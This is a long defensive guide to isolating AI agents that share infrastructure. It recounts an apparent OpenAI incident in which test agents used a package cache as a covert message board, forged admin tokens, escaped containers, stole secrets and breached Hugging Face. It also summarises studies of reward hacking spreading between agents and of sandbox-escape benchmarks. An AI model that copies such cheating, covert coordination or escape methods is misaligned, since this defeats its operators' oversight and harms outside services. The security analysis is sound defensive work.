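Six days later, in a separate test, agents from a different internal model found the encrypted signing key, the material for decrypting it and code for forging tokens. All three were in parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. The agents used them to forge an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. They didn't need a surviving account or a program still running on the server, so only replacing the signing key would have shut them out, as at Hugging Face.

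### Checking the figures of 1,200, 70,000 and 700

METR's figures cover July 7 to 13 and come from the second message board. They have since appeared in many accounts of the incident, often without an explanation of what they count.

| Figure | What METR counted | How to read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,200 agents | Runs whose records mentioned the board's location | A small share of the tens of thousands of runs that OpenAI started |
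| Over 70,000 messages and files | About 70,300 messages and 5,200 files | Far fewer than the 1.2 million entries on the board, because agents split each file across many folder names |
| About 700 agents in the attack | Runs that an AI classifier judged to have attacked Hugging Face or prepared to | Not the number that got inside, since searching online for leaked credentials also counted |

Elsewhere, METR gives the number of messages as about 63,000, which matches the total of its categories only if the roughly 6,900 coordination messages and automatic logs are excluded.

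The count of agents is probably close to complete for this board, because METR could match nearly all of 100 random messages to a run in its collection. The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on a classifier. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for this and most of its other analysis, although agents running that model had also taken part in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model gave misleading answers.

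The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't check OpenAI's own report. Almost all their evidence is from July 7 or later, and they can't independently confirm OpenAI's account of the notes in May or the leftover key on July 19.

The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions to the test. METR's classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many agents on the board already knew how to work out the answers but thought the program would also check how they had obtained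 them. It didn't, so they could have submitted the answers days earlier.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, calls the attack an offshoot of the agents' wider effort to cheat. Agents joined projects that had little to do with their own tasks. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, though some only briefly. These agents were already looking for ways to cheat, so the same messages might have had less effect on agents that weren't. Still, the operator of a shared service can't assume that an agent will ignore a neighbour's message just because the two have different tasks.

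### Choosing controls for each service

Removing a service is the surest way to close the path, and it is often practical. If the document reader always uses the same 20 packages, the company can include them in the reader's container image and cut off its access to the package mirror. A coding agent needs more flexibility because nobody knows in advance which packages it will need.

A package mirror can give coding agents read-only access to packages that a separate job has checked and loaded. In the 12-agent example, this would close the paths that the shared cache had opened between groups. The mirror also must not fetch missing packages on request or show an agent what others have asked for. Agents then have to wait for somebody to approve new packages, and the job that loads them needs strong protection because it can now affect every agent.

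When agents need to write data, each run should have its own storage and a credential that works only for that storage. Giving every run a different credential for the same folder would show which run wrote each file but wouldn't stop other runs from reading it.

Separate storage means more repeated work. If 12 agents each need the same 500 MB of packages, one shared cache downloads 500 MB in total, while 12 private caches download 6 GB. The company can avoid most of this duplication by giving each run a small private space and read-only access to a shared store of common packages.

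Services that fetch things for agents need their own outbound restrictions. They should connect only to approved destinations and refuse private addresses, even when an approved site redirects them there. The network should also enforce these restrictions, since an agent that takes over the service can change its settings. The restrictions will block some harmless requests to sites that are not on the approved list.

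Deleting a run's files when the run ends prevents later agents from finding them, but agents running at the same time can still communicate. Investigators may need the files, so the operator should first save a copy where no agent can read it.

The best combination depends on what the agents use the service for.

| Shared service | How agent A could affect agent B | Safer arrangement | Main cost |
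| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package mirror | A leaves a note or an altered package | Read-only access to approved packages | Delays for new packages |
| Cache | A replaces an entry that B trusts | A private cache for each run, with a read-only common one | Repeated downloads and calculations |
| Object storage | A uploads a file that B opens | Separate storage and credentials, with deletion after use | Agents can't easily share results |
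| Database | A writes a record that B treats as an instruction | Accounts limited to particular tables and actions | More accounts to manage |
| Message queue | A sends B a job under another agent's name | Separate queues, with senders identified by their credentials | Each new partnership needs setting up |
| Shared memory | A saves a false note that B later relies on | Separate memory for each task or customer | Agents have to relearn things |

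Object storage can work as a message queue even if nobody designed it as one. During the Hugging Face intrusion, compromised workers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. This let the agents control the workers without connecting to them directly.

A real queue should identify each sender by the credential it used, rather than the name in the message. On OpenAI's board, agents could post under any name, and on July 13 one accidentally impersonated another. Agents then started signing messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

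The company's summary database is harder to fix, because its purpose is to pass text from the document reader to the assistants. Separate storage would defeat that purpose. The company could limit most summaries to fixed fields, such as a price and a delivery date, which leave little room for instructions. Assistants that need the full text shouldn't have tools that can change anything important. This restriction makes them less useful but reduces the harm a malicious summary can do.

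Agents that are supposed to collaborate need a similar compromise. The operator can give the agents on one task a shared folder or queue, keep everyone else out, and delete it when the task ends.

### When false information reaches shared memory

Shared memory is saved notes or conversations that agents read later. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested how an error spreads through it in a smart-home system. A planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with one corrupted entry. Once the assistant had read the schedule, its memory carried the error into every later request, including some that controlled a desk lamp.

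The researchers raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, the error had typically affected 15 of 81 tasks and caused seven lamp commands, with 13 more still to come. Blocking the planner's faulty output at that point prevented none of the remaining 13, because the assistant already had the schedule. Stopping the affected team prevented all 13 but also shut down the assistant.

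AIRLOCK keeps a record of what each agent has read, so it can pause only the agents that received bad data. It stopped all 13 commands and left an unrelated automation agent running, but it saved none of the assistant's correct answers when the alert came late. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, keeping the faulty entry out of shared memory worked best, preserving all 45 correct answers compared with nine under AIRLOCK.

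Zhan and colleagues designed AIRLOCK for agents that don't try to evade it. It relies on every message passing through its controls, so it would miss messages in a package repository that it didn't monitor.

### OpenAI's new architecture

On July 20, OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment. It initially denied these workloads all outbound network access. It also blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed the repository from the environment.

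The microVMs wouldn't have stopped the first notes in May, because agents left those notes through an ordinary permitted connection. Removing Artifactory closed that connection, but agents also lost a convenient way to install software.

OpenAI's longer-term plan prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service. For specific jobs, these workloads can use a service that provides cached web content. OpenAI is also enforcing network restrictions at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, so that one failure doesn't open a path out. The remaining supporting services, including the web cache, also need isolation, because some agents communicated through a shared cache in July.

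Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research environments.

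In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's offline environments for training and testing, and how its strongest models attacked them. The agents still found ways to communicate across isolated tasks. In one case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, agents in separate microVMs exchanged information through the timing of a processor's cache, without a network or shared files. Most companies should secure their shared folders and package mirrors first, but an operator that must rule out all communication between two agents may need to run them on separate hardware.

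## Controlling credentials and calls between agents

After the inventory of the document reader's variables, the company has three credentials to replace: a database password, a key to its cloud storage and a key for the language model. It can move a secret into a file, replace it with a short-lived identity, or keep it outside the container, and a different method suits each service.

### Secrets in mounted files

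The summary database accepts only a password, so the company has to store one. Kubernetes can mount the password as a file inside the container instead of putting it in an environment variable. Red Hat (2025) considers this more secure because file permissions apply, whereas environment variables are widely visible in a running process. Using a file also means that a package installer started by the agent doesn't automatically get a copy of the password.

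Files are easier to update, too. According to Microsoft's *Secrets rotation of environment variables and mounted secrets in pods*, a new password reaches a mounted file while the pod is running, but it reaches an environment variable only after the pod restarts. If the company changes the password every night and cancels the old one, a stolen copy works for at most a day. However, Kubernetes' *Secrets* says that files mounted with the subPath option don't update.

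A compromised agent can still steal the password if it can read the file, so moving the password achieves little when the agent's main program and the code it runs share a user account. The Kubernetes documentation suggests splitting the work between two containers, one of which holds a key and uses it only for a simple job, such as signing messages for the other. An attacker would then have to trick the program in the other container into requesting a signature, which may be harder than making it read a file.

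Anyone who can create a pod in a Kubernetes namespace can mount any secret in that namespace, even without permission to read secrets directly. An orchestrator that starts a pod for every job can do this, so the namespace where its workers run should not contain other systems' passwords.

### Short-lived workload identities

An agent can use cloud storage without a stored key, because the platform can issue each running program a workload identity, a credential that is usually short-lived. In the identity layer of Podala Narasimha's reference architecture, every agent has its own service account, linked to a cloud role with few permissions. The cloud provider exchanges a token from the pod for temporary cloud credentials. The document reader's role would let it read only suppliers' documents.

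This token differs from the one the company removed earlier, which was for the Kubernetes API. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains that an operator can choose a token's lifetime and its audience, which is the service meant to accept it. Other services should reject the token. Kubernetes replaces the token in the file after 80% of its lifetime, or about 96 minutes for a two-hour token. A thief who copies that token can use it for between 24 minutes and two hours, until it expires.

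Deleting the pod also invalidates its token, but only for services that check the token with Kubernetes. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a stolen copy until it expires.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes newer tokens that require the agent to sign each request with a private key, so an attacker can't use a copied token without the key. If the key is in the same container as the token, an attacker there may be able to take both.

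None of this stops an attacker who still controls the container, since code running there can read every replacement token. In that case, the role's permissions matter more than the token's lifetime. Podala Narasimha recommends that a platform team control the links between service accounts and cloud roles. Otherwise, an agent with write access to its own namespace might edit a link and give itself a stronger role.

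### A proxy that adds the key

The language-model key can stay out of the container. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running a proxy outside the agent's boundary that adds the key to the agent's requests before forwarding them. The company's model service already works this way. Khan (2026), in *Your AI Coding Agent Can't Steal What It Never Had*, tried a similar arrangement in Docker's agent sandbox. The agent made dozens of authenticated calls with no key among its environment variables.

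*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stealing a secret from misusing it, and a proxy prevents only the theft. Suppose the company had put its old storage key, which could change everything in its cloud storage, behind a proxy. A compromised document reader would never see the key, but it could still send the proxy a request to delete every file. The proxy would add the key and pass the request on, and the storage service would accept the key and delete the files.

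Yu and colleagues compared four secret managers and credential proxies, including Anthropic's, and found that none tied a user's approval to one specific operation. They worked from public documentation and were proposing a rival design, but Anthropic's own guide also warns that an agent can send data to any domain its proxy allows.

A proxy can block some misuse by inspecting requests, but most web traffic is encrypted, and a proxy that forwards it without decrypting it can read little more than the destination. The operator can have the proxy decrypt the traffic, but the agent's container must then trust the proxy's certificate. It is often simpler to give the agent a tool server that offers a few fixed actions, such as "read this document", and makes the authenticated requests itself.

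| Where the credential is | What a compromised agent can steal | What it can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variable | The secret, which programs it starts normally inherit | Use the secret anywhere the service accepts it, until somebody changes it |
| Mounted file | The secret, if its account can read the file | The same, though changing the secret doesn't require a restart |
| Workload identity | A token that soon expires | Use all the identity's permissions, and collect new tokens while it controls the container |
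| Proxy outside the container | Not the key, only the data in responses | Make any request that the proxy accepts |

The proxy also has to check who is calling. The company's model service still doesn't check callers, but it could require a workload token meant only for that service.

### Microsoft's 86-second breach

*Breached in 86 seconds*, by Microsoft security researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026), reconstructs an intrusion from records of Microsoft's Kubernetes service. Identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in a pod running an AI model. The attacker needed no container escape and no catalogued software flaw.

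Sharma and Sedai observed that one such pod can hold credentials for three areas: the cluster's internal services, the systems that build and release software, and the company's Azure account. They also found that 51% of the workload identities they saw in production were inactive. These pods routinely install packages and request cloud credentials, so the attacker's installations and requests looked normal in the logs. The researchers don't report how many clusters or identities they examined, so it's hard to know how typical their figures are.

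They mainly recommend detecting a malicious package or model file before it reaches the pod. They don't recommend a particular way of storing credentials, but their observations support deleting unused identities and keeping build system credentials out of pods that only run a model. Short credential lifetimes would have helped less here, because an attacker who needs 86 seconds still has more than 58 minutes left on a one-hour token.

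### One call from agent A to agent B

Storing credentials more securely protects them but doesn't determine which requests one agent may make to another. Suppose an engineer asks a staff assistant whether the latest release of the supplier portal has finished installing, and the assistant has to ask the deployment agent. The company wants to let assistants request a deployment's status but never a restart. Its network rules let the assistant connect to the agent gateway but not directly to the deployment agent, so every request has to go through the gateway.

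The gateway first establishes which program is calling. It can use mutual TLS, in which both sides of an encrypted connection prove their identities with certificates, not just the server as on an ordinary website. Alternatively, the assistant can present a short-lived workload token whose audience is the gateway. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity system, argues that issuing certificates takes too long for agents that exist only briefly, so tokens may suit those agents better.

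The gateway also needs to know whom the assistant is working for. The assistant therefore passes on a token from the engineer's login. In Podala Narasimha's gateway layer, the gateway exchanges this for a narrower token that names both the person and the agent. The new one might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://agent-gateway.example.com",
  "aud": "deployment-agent",
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "staff-assistant" },
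  "scope": "deployment.status",
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1796429100
}
```

The "aud" field makes the token valid only at the deployment agent, so a thief couldn't use it on the calendar server. The "sub" field identifies the engineer, and "act" identifies the agent acting for the engineer. The two times at the end are 300 seconds apart, so the token expires after five minutes. The gateway has to issue a new token because nobody can edit a signed one without invalidating its signature.

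Next, the gateway checks the action and its arguments. It allows only what both the engineer and the assistant may do:

| Request from the assistant | May the engineer do this? | May the assistant? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status of supplier-portal | Yes | Yes | Forward |
| Restart supplier-portal | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Status of payroll | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Status of "supplier-portal, then restart it" | Not applicable | Not applicable | Refuse, because no deployment has that name |

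Without the engineer's identity, the gateway would have approved the payroll request, and anyone in the company could have used the assistant to look up systems they have no access to. A list of allowed actions would also let some harmful requests through. Podala Narasimha's example is an action that sets how many copies of a program should run. Changing the number from three to four is routine, but changing it to zero shuts the program down.

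The last row of the table is the easiest to get wrong. If the deployment agent accepts free text, the assistant can label a message as a status request and add a sentence asking for a restart. The gateway would approve the message based on its label, and the deployment agent's model might act on the added sentence. The status request should have only one field, which must exactly match a known deployment, and ordinary code should handle the request using a read-only credential.

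The deployment agent checks the token again before it replies. For each call, including refused ones, the gateway logs the engineer, assistant, action, arguments and decision. According to Podala Narasimha, a sudden rise in refusals is a strong sign that somebody is attempting prompt injection.

### What common tools provide

Many companies would have to add these checks themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three popular toolkits for building agents, running a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none stopped a hijacked agent from using tools outside its task. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules do somewhat better because they tie each token to one server, but they don't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another.

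Dantuluri and Sundi also built a small broker that issues a narrower credential at each delegation. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent with its parent's full credential could reach all 8,100 possible actions, because the simulation was designed so that this credential allowed everything. With the broker, the agent could reach 1.5 on average. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a gateway of this kind. Their speed result is probably more useful to an operator. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, far less than a language model needs to respond.

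### What authentication can't establish

Even if the gateway works perfectly, the assistant's certificate and the engineer's login remain valid after the assistant reads a summary with hidden instructions. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) notes that common identity systems establish who an agent is but not what each of its calls may do. They also can't establish why the agent is making a call.

In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the condition that the user's task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify the caller, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

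A gateway that passed on the read-only limit with the request would have blocked that payment. But if the user had asked the agent to pay invoices, paying a false invoice could have been within its authority. The receiving agent is unlikely to object because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

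Signing messages has the same limitation. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) proposes signed prompts so that an agent can verify where its input came from and detect changes. This would stop an outsider from impersonating the assistant, but a compromised assistant could still sign a malicious request correctly.

A compromised deployment agent could also send bad data back to the assistant. It could answer the status request with instructions, or report that a healthy portal has failed. As with the supplier summaries, the company can keep instructions out by allowing only fixed values, such as "installing", "running" and "failed", but the agent could still report a false status.

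### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents without receiving any instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

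The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In most of the team experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced further cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

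Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% at the end.

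These agents weren't hacked and all their communication was permitted, so a gateway that checked identities would have let every message through. However, the study didn't test network intrusion. The agents only had to copy a few lines of code, which is much easier than stealing a credential or breaking into another system, so the 94% isn't an estimate of how many agents would join an attack. METR's account of OpenAI's message board suggests that an intrusion can also spread through shared messages, but that wasn't a controlled experiment.

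The results also depend on the model and the setting. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem, so part of what spread was probably a method that worked on one problem rather than a lasting willingness to cheat.

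The most useful result for operators is that a bad submission can still influence other agents after it is rejected, if they can read it. It makes sense to keep refused submissions and requests in a log that agents can't open, although Vaid says researchers still need to test whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread.

### Narrow actions and human approval

An operator can limit the harm an agent's requests do even without being sure of its reasons. Podala Narasimha sorts tools by whether they observe, propose a change for somebody to review, or make the change directly. In production, agents can observe and propose freely, but they need a person's approval to make direct changes and can't delete anything. Under these rules, the staff assistant could get the portal's status by itself. The company could also let it propose a restart.

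The gateway would hold the proposed restart and show an engineer the exact arguments, the reason given and who requested it. The engineer's approval would cover only that action with those arguments, and it would expire. NVIDIA similarly advises against remembering approvals, because an attacker could reuse permission given for a good reason. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that circumstances can change while an action waits in a queue. The gateway should therefore check that the approval is still valid just before the restart.

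Yu and colleagues' protocol enforces this kind of approval with cryptography. The agent proposes an operation, the user's device signs that exact operation, and a separate program that holds the key carries it out. A compromised agent can propose any operation but never gets a reusable credential. This seems worth the trouble for payments or changes to live systems, but requiring a signature for every status request would make the assistant useless.

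If 12 agents each make 20 high-impact requests a day and an engineer needs two minutes to check each one properly, approvals take eight hours a day. NVIDIA warns that people who face constant requests start approving them without reading. It's better to allow safe actions automatically and require approval only for the few that could do serious damage.

The engineer also needs information that doesn't come from the agents. If a compromised deployment agent reports that the portal has failed, a restart will look sensible. A reading from the company's ordinary monitoring, placed beside the request, would show that the portal is running. Podala Narasimha also limits how many changes an agent can make in a given period. With a limit of one restart an hour, an engineer who is fooled once can't approve ten more restarts before somebody notices.

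## Testing the boundaries and responding when one fails

The example company has configured network policies, narrower credentials and an agent gateway, but it hasn't tested them yet. Kubernetes can accept a policy that the network plugin doesn't enforce, and a service can accept a token without checking who it is for. The company therefore has to test each boundary to find out whether it works.

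### A test plan for the example company

The company should test only its own systems and use dummy credentials and designated test endpoints, so that a test that crosses a broken boundary does no harm. A test endpoint can be a small server that only records each connection. A server that stands in for the deployment agent must be under the same network rules as the agent, but must not have the label that Kubernetes uses to send real requests to the agent.

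To test whether services check a token's purpose, the dummy credential has to be valid somewhere. A made-up string is a weak test because even a service that ignores purpose should refuse it. The gateway can issue a real token for a test identity that is only allowed to request the status of a dummy deployment, and the engineer then presents that token to other services.

Testers can check that runs are separate by having one run write a unique marker everywhere it can and another run search for it. The second run should search while the first is active and again after it has ended, since Eykholt and colleagues found data persisting between containers. It should also search folder names and cache listings, where OpenAI's agents left messages.

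| Test | Expected result | Evidence | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The document reader saves a dummy summary | The database accepts it | The new record | Document team |
| The reader connects to the test endpoint that stands in for the deployment agent | No connection | An empty endpoint log and a denial in the network plugin's log | Network team |
| The reader requests the cloud metadata address, over IPv4 and IPv6 | No response | Denials in the network plugin's log | Network team |
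| The reader looks up a name under the company's test domain | The cluster's DNS server refuses | Nothing arrives at the test domain's own server | Network team |
| Run B searches for run A's marker | B finds nothing | Service logs with A's writes and B's searches | Storage team |
| An assistant uses the dummy token to ask for the dummy deployment's status | The gateway returns the status | The gateway's log | Identity team |
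| The assistant presents the same token to a test copy of the calendar server | The server refuses | The server's log | Identity team |
| The assistant uses the token again after the company revokes it | The gateway refuses | The times of the revocation and the refusal | Identity team |
| The security team waits for an alert about the forbidden connection | An alert within ten minutes | The times of the connection and the alert | Security team |

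The engineer should run the network tests from the agent's own container, because a separate test pod would probably have different labels and therefore be subject to different network rules.

As in the reachability tests, an empty log counts as evidence only if the endpoint records a connection from a permitted container. Likewise, the storage team has to confirm that run A wrote its marker.

The owner is whoever has to fix a failure. If the reader reaches the test endpoint, the network team should close the connection and then rerun every test in the table, because a rushed fix can easily break a connection that agents need.

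### When to repeat the tests

Connection and credential tests take seconds, so the company can automate them and run them daily. It should repeat the full set after any change to the network plugin, a container image, a shared service or an agent's tools, and after every incident. OpenAI warns that seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check its controls and developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses.

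A script tests only the routes somebody thought of. AWS's *Incident response and forensics* recommends periodic penetration tests as well, and game days on which one team attacks the company's systems while another defends them. A game day also tests whether people act on an alert.

### What SandboxBench covers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes ready-made tests in a collection called Inspect Evals. One of them, *SandboxBench*, gives a language model 15 challenges inside a container. In eight, the model tries to escape to the host. In three, it tries to get a secret past network restrictions. In the other four, it tries to find planted credentials in places such as environment variables and settings files. Operators can replace the standard container with their own.

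To pass an escape challenge, the model has to write a specific text to a specific file on the host, and a separate container checks the file. This prevents false claims of success, but a model that could read the host's files but not change them would fail the challenge. The operator would then see "Contained" even though the host's secrets were exposed.

Even if every result is "Contained", the agents may not be isolated from one another. None of the challenges requires the model to contact a neighbouring agent, read another run's data or misuse a credential at a second service. The document reader in the original example could have passed every escape test and still sent its request to the deployment agent. The instructions for testing a custom sandbox also use a Docker Compose file, which wouldn't include the company's Kubernetes network policies.

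A "contained" result can also mean that the model never made a successful attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, passed 11 of the 15 challenges with hints. It failed one of the other four, a search for cloud metadata credentials, because the test environment had no metadata service. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the sandbox had protected them.

A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that a boundary holds. If a model can escape in 10% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. The operator would need 29 failures in a row to bring that figure below 5%, and would have to repeat the test for each new model.

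AISI has another benchmark with a similar name, SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. It puts each container inside a hardened virtual machine so that a successful escape does no damage. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the benchmark's 18 scenarios range from simple configuration mistakes to kernel attacks. The models often escaped by exploiting common mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios.

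Those results are from March 2026. On July 19, OpenAI's agents adapted published exploit code for a recent Linux kernel flaw and used it to get from a container to its host. SandboxEscapeBench is useful for checking the boundary between container and host, but it doesn't test the separation between agents either.

### Signals that a compromise is spreading

Between tests, the company has to rely on monitoring. Four signals are particularly useful for detecting spread between agents.

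| Signal | Example | Possible harmless cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new internal destination | The document reader contacts the calendar server for the first time | Somebody added a feature |
| Denied connections | One container tries 50 addresses in a minute | A service moved, and the agent keeps trying the old address |
| One credential used from several workloads | A coding agent's pod logs in with the reader's database account | The reader restarted with a new network address |
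| Unusual writes to a shared service | An agent that only installs packages creates 200 folders | Somebody gave the agent a new job |

These signals depend on the earlier controls. A port scan produces no policy denials on a network that allows every connection. Credential alerts work only if each workload has its own credential. At OpenAI, many runs shared one Artifactory credential, so its use from many containers was normal.

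Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recommends similar alerts for Kubernetes and cloud accounts, including alerts for refused requests from service accounts, rapid reading of many stored secrets, and use of one access token from several addresses. It advises against exempting a program from alerts just because it is an approved agent. This advice is consistent with the penetration tests in which monitoring missed an attack because it came from trusted internal services.

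Elastic also lists behaviour that suggests an autonomous agent rather than a person, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled attack with a malformed command. These clues can help an investigator, but they are too weak to justify automatic blocking, because a person running a faulty script could produce the same pattern.

### OpenAI's alerts of June 27 and July 5

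OpenAI's monitoring detected some of its agents' activity before the Hugging Face intrusion. On June 27, it raised an alert about port scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises that OpenAI was using as a test. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

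That was a serious misjudgement, though it is easier to see in hindsight. Agents that are supposed to attack software produce alarming traffic, so the responders may have thought the scanning was part of the test. But the message board and the route through Artifactory both crossed the boundary around the test. Agents had also created two Artifactory accounts with administrator powers the evening before, and OpenAI doesn't report that anyone found them on June 27.

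The next alert followed the Artifactory outage of July 4. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that somebody had gained administrator access to Artifactory. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. This response was much stronger than the one in June, but responders still treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. The rebuilt server was online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and agents reached the internet through it about 47 hours later.

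The leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board, although one internal team had seen an agent use it in May and responders had identified it on June 27. OpenAI says it is now defining which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between runs, and who may pause an experiment. A smaller company could at least keep one record of past alerts and require responders to check it before they close a new alert.

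### The alert of July 19

The next alert that OpenAI describes came on July 19, six days after the agents' activity at Hugging Face ended. It concerned unusual identity-related requests from Artifactory's cloud roles. At first, nothing connected it to the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced three days earlier.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 19, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
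| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain control of a host machine from inside a container |
| 16:35 | Agents create a privileged pod |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20, 00:55 | Responders delete the account |

Responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs, and most of the damage in the table happened during that time. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of models' written reasoning finds something concerning. If the paged teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. If staff had followed the second rule on July 19, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, before the agents read the secrets.

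OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents often discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it by applying an improved monitor to an incident it had already studied.

In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and that OpenAI's Artifactory address appeared in its evidence. Until then, the two companies hadn't known they were investigating the same incident.

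### What outlasts a run

The administrator account from July 19 still existed more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. Stopping a run ends its processes, but any Artifactory accounts or Kubernetes pods those processes created can remain, because they don't depend on the processes to keep existing.

Credentials can last much longer. On July 9, agents obtained Artifactory access tokens valid for a year. An agent from a later run could also use what it found in storage, as agents did with the signing key they found in Artifactory's cache. On July 19, agents created load balancers in OpenAI's public cloud. Load balancers pass incoming traffic to other systems, so these could have exposed some internal systems to the internet even after every agent had stopped.

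It can also be hard to find everything that needs stopping. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using the model family behind most of the intrusion. Six days later, it found another version of the model still running with little traffic.

A stop command may not end the task it targets. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the controls in common agent software. In A2A, an agent should try to cancel a task on request, "but success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol, the receiver may ignore a cancellation. The operator therefore has to check for running processes and recent actions instead of relying on the reply to the command.

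### The order of response

Suppose the company's monitoring reports that the document reader has tried to contact the deployment agent. The responders can work in this order:

1. **Isolate** the reader's pod without deleting it, and stop the orchestrator from sending it new work.
2. **Revoke** its database account, storage identity and model-service token, along with any other credential it could have read.
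3. **Preserve** the evidence, including memory, running processes, disks and the logs of shared services.
4. **Trace** which agents and people received anything from the reader.
5. **Rebuild** the reader from a clean image after fixing the cause.
6. **Retest** the boundaries before the new reader starts work.

Isolation comes first because it can stop an attack without destroying the contents of memory. But isolating the pod won't stop anyone from using a credential that has already left the container, so two responders should do the first two steps at the same time if possible.

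AWS suggests isolating a pod with a network policy that denies all its traffic. But a standard policy can't block connections that another policy allows, so responders should use a Cilium deny rule instead, and should prepare and test the rule before they need it.

A pod's network policy may also fail if the intruder controls the host. In that case, AWS recommends a cloud firewall rule around the whole machine, which affects every container on it. Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* suggests moving the other pods to different machines first. But if the intruder controlled the host, the responders should treat those pods' credentials as stolen too. Google's sample firewall rules also block only TCP, while most DNS lookups use UDP, so an intruder might still send data out through DNS.

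Revoking credentials is easier when each agent has its own. AWS warns that removing permissions from a shared cloud role can disrupt other workloads, which may tempt responders to delay. The company running the agents also has to replace any signing key that the intruder could have read.

Some evidence disappears when a container stops, so AWS recommends recording memory, processes and network connections before replacing it. The machine also needs protection against automatic deletion. Google Cloud notes that an intruder who notices the investigation may destroy data, and suggests deleting the workload before investigating further if that risk is too high. Deleting it stops the processes but loses evidence.

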